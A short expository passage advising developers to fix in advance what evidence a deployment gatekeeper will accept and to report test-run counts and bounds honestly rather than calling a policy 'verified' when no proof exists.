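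Developers can reduce the risk by deciding before the search what kind of evidence the gatekeeper will accept. They can also publish the number of runs, how they chose them and the resulting bound, instead of using the word "verified". If they promised a proof but have only 3,000 clean runs, they can still argue for letting the policy act, but the people it could harm should know that the evidence is a set of test runs and not a proof.
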